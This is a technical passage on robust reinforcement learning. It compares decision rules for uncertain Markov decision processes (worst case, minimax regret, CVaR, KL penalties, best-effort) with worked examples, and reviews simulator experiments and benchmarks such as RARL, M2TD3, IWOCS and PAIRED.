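In the first section's choice between "safe" and "fast", a learner that always plays safe has no regret against the max-min value of 5. If fast succeeds with probability p = 0.9 in every episode, this learner averages 4 units less per episode than it would by always playing fast. To meet a guarantee based on limited corruption, or on the opponent's actual policies, the learner would have to approach an average of 9.

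An infra-Bayesian guarantee depends on the learner's hypotheses. If the only hypothesis is that p can be anything from 0.4 to 0.95 at any time, the learner only has to match 5. If it also has a regret guarantee for the hypothesis that p never falls below 0.8, and that hypothesis is true, it has to approach 8. The designer can recover some of the lost performance by adding narrower hypotheses, provided the learner tries fast often enough to find out which are true.

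## Other ways to score a policy over the same set of environments

A designer who finds the worst-case rule too cautious can keep the same set of environments but score policies differently. Other rules account for the best policy's reward in each environment, the environment's plausibility, or its distance from the nominal model.

### One choice under several rules

In the first section's example, the safe action always returns 5 and the fast action returns 10p on average, where p lies between 0.4 and 0.95 and the nominal estimate is 0.9. The table scores both actions, using a uniform distribution over the interval for rules that need probabilities for p.

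| Rule | Safe | Fast | Selected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return under the nominal model | 5 | 9 | Fast |
| Worst case | 5 | 4 | Safe |
| Highest regret (lower is better) | 4.5 | 1 | Fast |
| Average over the models | 5 | 6.75 | Fast |
| 10th percentile of the models | 5 | 4.55 | Safe |
| 25th percentile of the models | 5 | 5.38 | Fast |
| Average over the worst 25% of models | 5 | 4.69 | Safe |
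| Penalised adversary, price 5 | 5 | 7.53 | Fast |
| Penalised adversary, price 2 | 5 | 4.49 | Safe |

Fast returns less than safe only if p is below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. The percentile rule therefore selects fast if the designer tolerates a failure probability above 18%. Averaging over the worst models is stricter and selects fast only if "worst" covers more than 36% of them. Two designers who agree about p and both focus on the worst 25% of models can therefore make opposite choices, because at 25% the percentile rule selects fast and averaging selects safe.

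### Minimax regret

Regret here is the shortfall of a fixed policy from the best policy for the same kernel. It covers a single run and has nothing to do with losses during learning. The minimax regret rule looks for

min over π of { max over P in U of [ max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P) ] }

Safe has its highest regret, 4.5, at p = 0.95, where fast would have returned 9.5. Fast has its highest regret, 1, at p = 0.4. If the designer chooses fast with probability q, the regret is 4.5(1 − q) at p = 0.95 and q at p = 0.4. The two are equal at q = 0.818, which lowers the highest regret to 0.818. This mixture has a worst-case return of 4.18, which is 0.82 less than the best available worst-case return.

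Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the minimax regret rule to problems with known transitions and uncertain rewards. They describe the guarantee as a bound on loss, meaning that whatever the true rewards are, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than the chosen policy's maximum regret. They also use regret to decide which questions to ask a user about the rewards, since an answer is useful only if it could reduce the possible loss. They note that Savage suggested the criterion but did not endorse it.

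Regret is much harder to compute than a worst-case return, even for rectangular sets. An adversary that minimises a return makes each state's transitions as bad as possible, but one that maximises regret has to make them bad for the designer's policy and good for the comparison policy, and both policies may pass through the same state. Suppose a junction leads to a reward of 1 with unknown probability p. If the comparison policy reaches the junction with probability 0.6 and the designer's policy with probability 0.3, the junction adds 0.3p to the regret, so the adversary chooses a high p. If the two probabilities are swapped, it chooses a low p. The worst p therefore depends on how likely each policy is to reach the junction, which dynamic programming ignores.

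Complexity results confirm the difference between worst-case return and regret. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that, for state-action-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a stationary deterministic policy's worst-case return reaches a given threshold. Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow proved in 2016 that finding a policy's highest regret is NP-hard for rectangular sets. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding the lowest achievable regret is NP-hard and coNP-hard for state-action-rectangular sets, even when every uncertain transition has only two possible next states.

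Practical methods therefore approximate. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, start from a finite list of complete models and a task that ends at a goal. Under a single known model, a policy's regret is the expected sum of the losses from its individual choices. The loss from a choice is the extra cost of making it once and acting optimally afterwards. This gives a Bellman equation for regret, and the method adds an adversary:

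1. The designer commits to a plan for the next n steps.
2. The adversary picks the model from the list that maximises regret and has to keep it for those n steps.
3. The process repeats from wherever it has arrived, and the adversary may now pick a different model.

With n = 1, the adversary can combine the worst parts of different models. Larger values of n keep each model intact for longer, and multiplying n by a whole number never raises the computed bound on regret. However, the computation needed to find each plan grows very quickly with n.

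The paper also claimed that n = 1 gives the exact answer for rectangular sets. Rigter (2022) withdrew this claim in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The method is an approximation for rectangular sets too, because it values the comparison policy's future under the model chosen for the current step, although the adversary may choose another model for later steps. The experiments are unaffected because they used models with linked errors.

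Those experiments covered medical treatment, a rescue robot crossing a grid with hidden swamps and obstacles, and an underwater glider. The glider had to reach its goal under any of 12 hourly forecasts of real currents in the Norwegian Sea. In general, the new method had lower maximum regret than the standard robust policy, a policy for the average model and an earlier approximation that compares only immediate costs. The main competing method was an exact search for the best stationary deterministic policy, which could not solve the medical problems within the ten-minute limit. With larger n, the new method also outperformed this search, because its plans can depend on the time step.

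The results were less clear when Rigter and colleagues tested every policy on 100 models that had not been used for planning. In the glider task, several methods performed about equally well. In the medical task, the method with the lowest regret on the planning models no longer had the lowest regret on the new ones. Rigter and colleagues also scored the policies by regret, so their results show that the method optimises its objective well, but not whether regret is the right objective.

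The main objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the example had a third action that returns 20(1 − p), which is 12 at p = 0.4 and 1 at p = 0.95. Its highest regret would be 8.5. The highest regret of fast would rise from 1 to 8 and that of safe from 4.5 to 7, because the third action returns more than either at p = 0.4. A designer using minimax regret to pick a single action would switch from fast to safe. The worst-case rule selects safe with or without the third action.

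### Averages over the set

If the designer can put a probability distribution f on the kernels, the simplest alternative is the average return:

max over π of E[ R(π, P) ], with P drawn from f

Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, call this a soft-robust objective. They assume that f draws each state's transitions independently, and reduce the problem to planning in the average model, an ordinary MDP. In their pole-balancing tests, the soft-robust policy beat the robust policy near the nominal pole length and beat the ordinary policy on longer poles. Some choices of weights made the soft-robust policy more aggressive than others.

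The reduction is right if nature draws a new transition kernel at every step. If the kernel is unknown but fixed, the average model can be misleading. Suppose a process leaves a good state with probability 0.5 per step and returns to it with probability 0.1 or 0.9, both equally likely. In the long run it spends 17% of its time in the good state under the first kernel and 64% under the second, an average of 40%. The average model has a return probability of 0.5, so it predicts 50%.

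Scoring policies on the average model also leaves out the value of learning. In the two-kernel example from the first section, with both kernels equally likely, every policy returns 2.37 under the average model, but the policy that learns from its first round returns 4.29 under either kernel.

In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) compute a policy's return under each transition kernel, keeping that kernel fixed throughout, and average the returns over a distribution f of kernels. They prove that the predicted return is correct on average if the true kernel comes from f, but finding the policy that maximises this average is NP-hard. In a simulation with five states, three actions and 100 observed transitions, planning with the observed frequencies consistently predicted higher returns than the policy achieved. Planning with the average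 model reduced this error only slightly.

Averages also need a defensible f, and a good average can hide a disaster in an unlikely model.

### Tail risk and its hidden adversary

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst fraction δ of cases. Applied to models, it is

CVaR(π) = max over b of { b − E[ max(b − R(π, P), 0) ] / δ }

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level δ equals the ordinary average return when δ = 1, and approaches the worst case over the models to which the distribution f gives positive probability as δ approaches zero. Lobo and colleagues score a policy by (1 − λ) times the average return plus λ times CVaR, where λ is between 0 and 1.

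Unlike the percentile rule, CVaR accounts for how bad the worst models are. Suppose the lowest tenth of the models in the safe/fast example had p = 0 instead of values just above 0.4. The 25th percentile of fast would still be 5.38, but its CVaR, the average over the worst 25%, would fall from 4.69 to 2.98.

CVaR is also a worst-case rule, but over distributions instead of single models. The adversary starts from f and may multiply each model's probability by up to 1/δ, as long as the total stays at 1. With δ = 0.25, the most damaging response is to multiply the probabilities of the worst quarter by four and set the rest to zero, which gives the average over that quarter. Lobo and colleagues prove that their mixture corresponds to an adversary who may multiply each probability by any factor between 1 − λ and 1 − λ + λ/δ, again keeping the total at 1. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the factors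 range from 0.5 to 5.5, so every model keeps at least half its original probability, and a model can dominate the calculation only if f already gave it substantial weight.

So far CVaR has been applied to models, with each model scored by its average return over chance outcomes. A designer can instead apply it to the outcomes. With p uniform over its interval, a single attempt at fast fails with probability 0.325, so its return averages only 3.5 over the worst half of all outcomes, compared with 5.38 over the worst half of the models. CVaR over outcomes therefore favours safe, while CVaR over models favours fast. Rigter extends the outcome version to learners that update their beliefs as they act, and shows that it equals the expected return against an adversary who distorts both the prior over models and the transition probabilities within each model.

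Optimising Lobo and colleagues' mixture is NP-hard. They give an exact method for deterministic policies in small problems, and an approximation for larger ones that builds a state-rectangular set from the adversary's permitted reweightings. Another shortcut is to apply CVaR afresh at every step, which makes dynamic programming possible but assumes bad luck at each one. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, reports five test problems in which policies from this nested version scored worse than policies that ignored risk.

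Lobo and colleagues tested the mixture on a pest-control problem with 51 levels of infestation and five pesticide options. They estimated the models from 300 observed transitions. The nominal policy had the highest average profit but a substantial chance of losing more than $5,000. A robust policy built from credible regions reduced this risk but lowered average profit, and it still left a long tail of losses. The mixture achieved better combinations of average and tail performance. In a second test, on chemotherapy schedules, a higher λ improved tail performance on the 100 models used for training, but this did not fully hold on 50 new ones.

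The remaining objection is that the designer must supply f, δ and λ. The tail of f matters most here, and it is also the part we can learn least about from data.

### Charging the adversary for distance

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought worst-case methods from control theory into economics, notably in their book *Robustness* (2008). One of their formulations has no boundary around the set. The adversary may choose any distribution p but pays a price θ for each unit of KL divergence from the nominal p₀. For a single step with values z, the score is

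min over p of { Σ p(s′)z(s′) + θ KL(p‖p₀) } = −θ ln Σ p₀(s′)e^(−z(s′)/θ)

A high penalty θ keeps the adversary close to the nominal model, while a low one lets it deviate almost freely. In the example, the fast policy scores higher than the safe one if θ is above 2.28. At θ = 5, the adversary lowers p from 0.9 to 0.55 and the fast policy scores 7.53.

Under any p, a policy's return is at least this score minus θ times that model's divergence from the nominal one. At p = 0.4 the divergence is 0.75, so the bound for fast is 3.78. Its actual return there is 4, which is below the score but above the bound. This bound weakens steadily as the divergence grows, whereas a KL set gives a single lower bound for every model inside it and none for models outside.

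Penalizing divergence is closely related to penalizing disturbances in the control game. If random noise has variance 1, shifting its mean by w adds w²/2 to the divergence, so a penalty of θ per unit of divergence equals a penalty of γ² = θ/2 per unit of disturbance energy. For the one-variable system in the section on linear control, θ = 8 gives the same gain, 0.758, as γ² = 4.

Planning is easy if the adversary's later penalties are discounted like later rewards. The formula then replaces the average over next states in the ordinary Bellman equation, and value iteration converges. Planning also doesn't require the search over λ that a KL set does.

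Economists and engineers call this formula the entropic risk measure. A designer who fully trusts the nominal model but dislikes variable outcomes would compute the same score, so it is impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a designer doubts the model or is averse to risk. Petrik points out that the entropic risk measure is the only common one, apart from the plain average and the worst case, that allows a step-by-step calculation without distorting the overall objective. When it is applied to the whole discounted return, the best policy becomes less cautious over time because discounting makes later rewards smaller. With a discount factor of 0.9, risk aversion falls to a tenth of its initial level after 22 steps.

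Petrik objects that the result depends on the unit of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10 and leaves θ at 5, fast scores 11.5 and safe scores 50, so the choice switches from fast to safe. Hansen and Sargent answer this by setting θ according to how easily data could distinguish the adversary's model from the nominal one. With the original rewards and θ = 5, fast succeeds with probability 0.55 under the adversary's model and 0.9 under the nominal one. After ten attempts, the best statistical test would still confuse the two models about 8% of the time. A designer with thousands of past attempts would have reason to set a higher θ.

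### Best-effort policies

The criteria so far can all select a policy whose worst case is below the best achievable. The best-effort rule of Abate and colleagues, the tie-break from the first section, avoids this by comparing only policies that already have the highest robust value. It discards any policy that another dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well under every kernel and better under at least one.

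This refinement does not lower the robust value. Suppose π has the best possible worst case and π′ dominates it. The return of π′ is at least that of π under every kernel, so its minimum is at least as high, and π′ also has the best possible worst case. Abate and colleagues prove that every state-rectangular problem has a policy that achieves the best possible worst case and is not dominated by any other policy.

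Their algorithm narrows the candidates in stages:

1. Find all policies with the highest worst-case return. If there is only one, it is best-effort.
2. Among these, keep the policies with the highest best-case return. If only one remains, stop.
3. Compare how fast the return rises as each state's transitions move from the worst case towards the best, and keep the actions with the fastest rise.
4. If a tie remains, make a similar comparison starting from the best case.

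Abate and colleagues tested the tie-break on grids with slippery floors, where a robot could move in each direction with either of two actions. The first action had a fixed probability of slipping. The second had a probability that could lie anywhere from a lower value up to that fixed one, so it had the same worst case but was never worse and could be better. Without the tie-break, PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, tended to keep whichever action came first in the model file. It chose the better action in 85–90% of states when that action came first, but in only 21–23% when it came second. With the tie-break, it chose the better action in every state. On a grid of 10,000 states, the tie-break raised the running time from about 50 to 55 seconds.

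The method helps only when policies tie for the highest floor, and these grids were designed to contain such ties. In the safe/fast example, safe has the higher floor, so the tie-break changes nothing. If the interval began at 0.5, both actions would have a floor of 5 and the tie-break would select fast. If it began at 0.499, the method would select safe again, although fast could return up to 9.5. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies whose robust value is close to the best, but that version would accept a lower floor.

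The algorithm also compares only stationary policies, so it would not find a policy that learns as it goes. And it can make odd choices between policies that do not dominate each other. At the second stage, it picks a policy with a slightly higher best case even if another policy does much better in almost every other environment.

### Arguments for the worst-case rule

The worst-case rule needs no probabilities over models, which is an advantage because distributions that seem neutral can disagree. A designer who knows only that p is between 0.4 and 0.95 might take p to be uniform, which gives fast an average of 6.75 and an 18% chance of doing worse than safe. If the designer instead takes the average number of attempts per success, 1/p, to be uniform, fast has an average of 5.98 and a 35% chance of doing worse. The usual reply is that the set plays the role of a prior, since the designer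 must include or exclude each model. As the first section showed, the lower limit on p alone determines the worst-case choice, whereas a small change in that limit hardly affects either average.

A floor is also easy to state and to check against a requirement. Rigter repeats an argument that passengers and regulators are unlikely to be reassured that a self-driving car usually avoids crashes, and would be more convinced by a design that acts conservatively even in unlikely situations. But every policy has a floor, including those that other rules select. The minimax regret mixture, for example, has a floor of 4.18. A designer who must state a floor therefore has to calculate it, but has to maximise it only if no lower floor would meet the requirement.

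The case for scoring a policy by its worst outcome is strongest when there is a real opponent. An attacker who studies a security policy will look for its weakest point, and the frequencies of past attacks may be a poor guide to the next one. The adversary in the objective then serves as a prediction of how the attacker will behave. But few opponents want only to do harm. A competitor maximising its own profit may not make the most damaging move, and the max-min policy then gives up performance to guard against it.

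### Arguments against it

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to judging options only by their worst outcomes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a critique of the philosopher John Rawls. Harsanyi imagines someone in New York who can take a tedious, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The plane might crash, so a person who compares only the worst outcomes has to stay in New York, and could never cross a street either.

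Robust MDPs avoid the problem in the original example because they average over chance within each model. Suppose the good job is worth 100, the poor one 10 and a crash −1,000,000, and the probability of a crash is known to be one in ten million. Flying is then worth about 99.9, so the robust policy takes the flight. The problem returns if the probability is uncertain. If the set allows crash probabilities up to one in 10,000, flying has a robust value of about zero, so the policy stays in New York. The designer then needs a better reason for that upper limit than that it cannot be ruled out, since that reason would justify almost any limit.

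A related objection is that a single implausible model can determine the result. If p = 0.1 is added to the set in the safe/fast example with a probability of one in a thousand, the worst case of fast falls from 4 to 1. Its average hardly changes, and its average over the worst 25% of models falls only from 4.69 to 4.67. Minimax regret has the same problem, since the probability of choosing fast falls from 0.818 to 0.529. Defenders of the worst-case rule can answer that people are worst at estimating the probabilities of rare models. If the true probability were one in five, a designer who averaged would have been badly misled, while the worst-case guarantee would still have held. That answer supports including a model when there is an independent reason to fear it, such as a known way for equipment to fail.

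Finally, the worst-case rule scores a policy only by its floor. If fast returned 4.99 at p = 0.4 and a million at every other p, the rule would still select safe. Best-effort policies do not help, because the floors are not exactly equal. A designer can instead treat the floor as a requirement and maximise something else subject to it. In the original example, if any floor of at least 4.5 is acceptable, choosing fast half the time meets the requirement and returns 7 under the nominal model, compared with 5 for safe. The designer gives up half a unit of guaranteed return for two units of nominal return, and must state how low a floor is acceptable.

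## Experiments in simulators

A simulated walking robot has dozens of continuous state variables, so a table can't hold its robust values. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead, typically an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates returns. Nobody can compute the robust value of such a policy exactly, so researchers have to search for bad environments during training, while the policy is still changing, and again when they test the trained policy.

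Most experiments use tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Among the simulated robots, Hopper has one leg, Walker has two and Ant has four. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. All four are rewarded for moving forward. The uncertain quantities are usually masses, friction and outside forces.

### Three adversaries and a baseline without one

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), introduced by Pinto and colleagues in 2017, trains a second network to apply forces to the robot at every step, for example by pushing Hopper's foot. This network is a dynamic adversary whose reward is the negative of the robot's, and a cap on its force sets the radius of the uncertainty set. The robot and the adversary train in alternation, which can become unstable even in linear games.

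Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, use an adversary that picks physical parameters and keeps them for a whole episode. This suits mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly, or a robot that ages too slowly to change within an episode. Their method, M2TD3, builds on a standard actor-critic algorithm called TD3. The critic receives the physical parameters ω as an extra input, so it can estimate the return for any ω in the set. Training repeats these steps:

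1. Draw an ω, run the robot with it and store the result.
2. Fit the critic to the stored results.
3. Adjust the current guess at the worst ω to lower the critic's estimate, and adjust the actor to raise the estimate at that guess.

M2TD3 keeps several guesses at the worst case and trains the actor against the worst of them. With only one guess, the actor and the guess could keep changing in response to each other, because a gait that suits slippery ground may fail on rough ground and vice versa. M2TD3 replaces a guess with a random one if it is too close to another or is rarely the worst. The search still depends on the critic, so it can miss the real worst case if the critic is wrong about part of the set.

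Incremental worst-case search, or IWOCS, the method of *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, replaces the game with a series of ordinary training problems:

1. Train a policy and its value function in one environment.
2. Search the set for the environment in which the current combined policy does worst.
3. Train another ordinary policy for that environment and add it to the list.
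4. In each state, follow the policy on the list whose value estimate is lowest, and return to step 2.

The process stops when the worst score found matches the predicted one. Each policy applies only in states that resemble its training data, and in other states the robot uses a default policy.

IWOCS relies on strong duality for state-action-rectangular sets, but sets of masses and friction coefficients are not rectangular. The two-kernel example from the first section shows how the method can fail on non-rectangular sets. With γ = 0.9, the best policy for a known kernel returns 4.74, and a wrong first choice lowers this to 3.84. Each action is wrong under one of the kernels, so the lower of the two value estimates is 3.84 for either action. IWOCS would predict a worst-case return of 3.84 and pick one action, whose actual worst-case return is zero. The search would reveal this error, but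 both kernels are already on the list, so further training would not correct it.

Domain randomisation is the main baseline for robust methods. It draws new simulator parameters at random for each episode and trains an ordinary policy in the resulting environments, so it maximises the average return over the parameter set. It needs the same adjustable simulator as M2TD3 and IWOCS but no adversary, so a robust method has to achieve a better worst-case return to justify its extra complexity.

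### Worst-case and average scores

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* compares the four methods on 11 tasks with ten random seeds each. The tests vary two or three physical parameters over ten values each, giving a grid of 100 or 1,000 environments. Training lasted four million steps with two parameters and five million with three. All scores except those of IWOCS come from Tanabe and colleagues' experiments. The table shows scores, in thousands of points, for the Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper tasks. The number after each task name is the number of parameters varied, and "DR" stands for domain randomisation.

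| Task | RARL, worst | DR, worst | DR, average | M2TD3, worst | M2TD3, average | IWOCS, worst | IWOCS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | −1.77 | 1.64 | 6.32 | 4.13 | 5.44 | 0.90 | 5.53 |
| Ant, 3 | −2.38 | −0.32 | 3.62 | 0.10 | 2.66 | −0.52 | 2.63 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | −0.70 | 2.12 | 5.79 | 2.61 | 4.35 | 1.81 | 6.26 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 | −0.81 | 1.09 | 5.54 | 0.93 | 3.79 | 0.25 | 6.19 |
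| Hopper, 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 0.53 | 2.51 | 3.27 | 3.73 |
| Hopper, 3 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1.50 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.27 | 3.34 |

RARL has the lowest worst-case score in every row, below even domain randomisation, which does not search for a worst case. In the other five tasks, RARL comes out ahead only once, by a margin well within the error. The table omits RARL's average scores because those the paper gives for HalfCheetah and Hopper are identical to the worst-case scores, presumably by mistake.

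M2TD3 has a higher worst-case score than domain randomisation in five of the six rows and a lower average score in five. The size of the trade-off varies a lot. On Ant with two parameters, M2TD3 raises the worst case by 2,490 points and lowers the average by 880. On HalfCheetah with two parameters, it raises the worst case by 490 and lowers the average by 1,440. On HalfCheetah with three parameters, both scores are lower, although the worst-case difference is too small to be meaningful.

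IWOCS is far ahead on Hopper, but its worst case is lower than domain randomisation's on Ant and HalfCheetah. The paper suggests that the Ant ranges are partly to blame, because an ant with almost no mass or friction moves chaotically. The ranges are wide. The torso's nominal mass is 0.33, and the set includes masses from 0.1 up to 3.0, which is about nine times the nominal value.

### The effect of the underlying algorithm

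The comparison is not quite fair to RARL, because it ran on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, while domain randomisation ran on TD3. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) built every method on TD3 with the same network design. They trained each for five million steps with ten seeds and varied three parameters. Each cell below gives the worst-case score, then the average.

| Task | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 | RARL |
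|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 / 2,600 | 20 / 7,501 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 960 / 4,651 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 / 2,351 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 2,032 / 4,001 | −212 / 207 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 245 / 1,688 | 274 / 1,193 | 170 / 276 |
| Walker | 114 / 2,965 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 2,214 / 4,311 | 360 / 2,493 |
| Humanoid standing up | 64,577 / 100,533 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 71,901 / 109,598 | 67,822 / 104,765 |

On equal terms, RARL has a better worst-case score than domain randomisation on Ant and the humanoid task, but still a lower one on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. (The paper's text lists these exceptions the wrong way round.) RARL's worst case is better than ordinary training's on all five tasks, but its average is lower than ordinary training's on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Domain randomisation has the best average on all five tasks, and M2TD3 has the best worst case on four. The humanoid scores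 vary so much between seeds that their ranking means little.

The two studies also report different worst-case scores for M2TD3 on what should be the same task, Ant with three parameters. It scores 100 points in the first study and 2,323 in the second, with the same parameter ranges and training length. This gap is several times larger than the gap between M2TD3 and domain randomisation in the first study. A different simulator version might explain it, but scores from different papers can't be combined into one ranking.

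The underlying algorithm also accounts for much of IWOCS's success on Hopper. IWOCS trains its policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random. Plain SAC, trained only in the nominal environment with no adversary or random parameters, had a worst case of about 1,400 on Hopper with two parameters, compared with 533 for M2TD3.

The default policy matters even more. IWOCS starts from a policy trained with domain randomisation for 1.6 million steps, and on Hopper this policy already had a worst-case score of 3,350. After a round of training on the environment that the search had found, the next search returned the same environment and score in all ten runs, so the worst-case search added nothing on this task. On HalfCheetah, a version that searches a grid raised the worst-case score from 1,570 to about 3,020.

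The default policy's score was also identical in all ten runs of each task, which suggests that the runs shared a single default policy. If so, the ten Hopper results are close to one result, and their small spread is weak evidence of what a second attempt would produce.

### Opponents that are too strong

An opponent that only minimises the robot's return may knock the robot over and keep it on the floor, where it learns little about walking. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a simulated walker, whose torso was often close to the ground and its speed near zero during adversarial training.

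Their method, RACER, changes the opponent's reward to

−(r + R(s))

where r is the robot's reward and R(s) is a risk score that rises when, for example, the torso is too low. The opponent now loses reward by keeping the robot in danger, so it attacks mainly when the robot is stable. RACER also penalises disagreement between the two critics that SAC trains. SAC uses the lower of their two estimates, so a large disagreement makes the learner underestimate returns.

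Wu and colleagues compared RACER with RARL and three of its successors on four tasks with five seeds. After training, they froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it, which is a harder test than using the opponent from training. RACER had the highest mean score on every task. On the walking task, it scored 300 and RARL scored 258. On a running task, it scored 310 and QARL, the next best, scored 293. These leads are about 1.4 and 0.8 standard errors, so the ranking is tentative.

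The new opponents may also have been weak. On a cart-pole balancing task, RARL, QARL and RACER all scored between 497.8 and 498.5 under attack, while an ordinary SAC policy scored 498.5 without any opponent. These scores are too close to show which method is better. The study also has no domain randomisation baseline, so it doesn't show whether the improved opponent is worth using.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the attack to the situation instead. Their example is a narrow bridge. In an open field, a robot can recover from a strong disturbance, but the same disturbance on the bridge makes crossing impossible. If the bridge is the only route, no amount of training against a full-strength opponent will help. They therefore allow an attack only if a policy adapted to it could still achieve at least

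worst + α × (nominal − worst)

Here "nominal" is the best return without an attack, "worst" is the best return under the strongest attack, and α is between 0 and 1. If nominal is 10, worst is 2 and α is 0.3, a return of at least 4.4 must still be achievable under every permitted attack.

Under this rule, the policy in effect optimises a weighted average of nominal and worst-case performance, so the designer no longer gets the best possible worst-case return over the original set. Roughly, the learner picks a safer route only if its gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1−α) times its loss in the nominal case. Suppose a second route has a nominal return of 8 and a worst-case return of 3, which is 2 less than the first route in the nominal case and 1 more in the worst case. The learner takes it at α = 0.3, where the gain must exceed 0.86, but not at α = 0.5, where the gain must exceed 2.

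In a small grid world, ordinary robust value iteration produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal, while a version with α = 0.3 produced one that reached it. For neural networks, Schott and colleagues train an additional critic to estimate how strong an attack can be tolerated in each situation. Intermediate values of α gave policies that withstood a wider range of attack strengths than policies trained at a fixed or random strength, without losing nominal performance.

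### Adversaries that design levels

This difficulty is worse when the adversary controls the layout of the environment. Suppose it can place walls in a maze, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An adversary that minimises the return will wall off the goal. Every policy then scores zero, so the learner gets no signal to improve.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed maximising regret instead. An unsolvable maze has no regret, because the best possible policy fails there too. The best policy for a new maze is unknown, so the paper's method, PAIRED, trains a second robot, the antagonist, and estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the first robot's. The level designer and the antagonist are trained to increase this difference, and the first robot is trained to reduce it.

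The estimated regret is zero if both robots fail in a maze or both solve it. If the antagonist solves a maze 90% of the time and the first robot solves it 20% of the time, the estimate is 0.7. Training therefore steers the designer towards mazes that are solvable but that the first robot has not yet mastered, and these become harder as the robot improves. If all three learners reach an equilibrium, the first robot's policy minimises maximum regret. In the experiments, robots trained with PAIRED solved unfamiliar, more complex mazes more often than robots trained with domain randomisation or a return-minimising designer.

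The antagonist's skill limits the accuracy of the estimate. If both robots fail in a maze that a better policy could solve, the designer gets no reward for choosing that maze.

Choosing levels by regret can also stall learning, because some regret cannot be removed, as Beukman and colleagues showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Suppose a prize of 1 is behind one of two doors, and the robot gets no clue and only one try. The comparison policy for each level opens the correct door and gets 1, while a robot that guesses averages 0.5, so its regret stays at 0.5. Suppose the robot also has a regret of 0.4 in ordinary mazes, which practice could reduce to zero. A designer that maximises regret keeps choosing the two doors, so the robot never practises in the mazes. The robot already satisfies the minimax regret criterion, because no policy has a maximum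 regret below 0.5.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy first lowers the highest regret as far as possible. It then keeps the robot's behaviour unchanged in the situations produced by the levels with that regret, and minimises the highest regret over the remaining levels. This resembles the best-effort tie-break for robust MDPs.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applied the regret objective to a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal because the right and wrong goals required the same behaviour in training. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the same corner. A mouse that has learned to go to that corner behaves differently from one that has learned to find cheese only when the cheese is somewhere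 else.

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in one training level in 1,000, and finding it is worth 1. A policy that always goes to the corner then reduces the average return by only 0.001, so training for the average return may stop before correcting the mistake. The policy's maximum regret is 1, so a designer that maximises regret would choose those rare levels. The paper proves that a policy can pursue the wrong goal when its average return is close to the best possible, but not when its maximum regret is close to the lowest possible.

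In the experiments, domain randomisation produced policies with the wrong goal when levels that distinguish the two goals were rare. Regret-based designers were more resistant to this, though they did not always find the minimax regret policy. The method still needs some of these levels, because both policies have zero regret if the designer can never move the cheese out of the corner.

### Broader benchmarks

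The MuJoCo comparisons cover a handful of robots and few kinds of disturbance. Robust-Gymnasium, which Gu and colleagues released in 2025, offers more than 60 tasks and can disturb the robot's observations, actions, dynamics and rewards. It is mainly a collection of test environments, and its evaluations include only four robust algorithms, according to *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

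Their own benchmark, from October 2026, includes 17 robust algorithms and six ordinary ones. The main comparison tests 14 of the robust algorithms and all six ordinary ones on locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, with five seeds and 220 disturbances. On the locomotion tasks, the mildest level of disturbance changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% and the most severe by 40%. Scores are scaled so that 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 that of a strong reference policy.

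The robust methods led the ordinary ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level. Their lead was smallest, at 5.1 points, at the most severe level, where a designer would need it most. Part of the lead came from better underlying algorithms. Compared with their own base algorithms, methods that learn by interaction gained 5.5 points if they changed the learning rule and 6.6 if they changed the training environment, as RARL and domain randomisation do. For methods that learn from fixed datasets, the gains ranged from −0.1 to 3.8.

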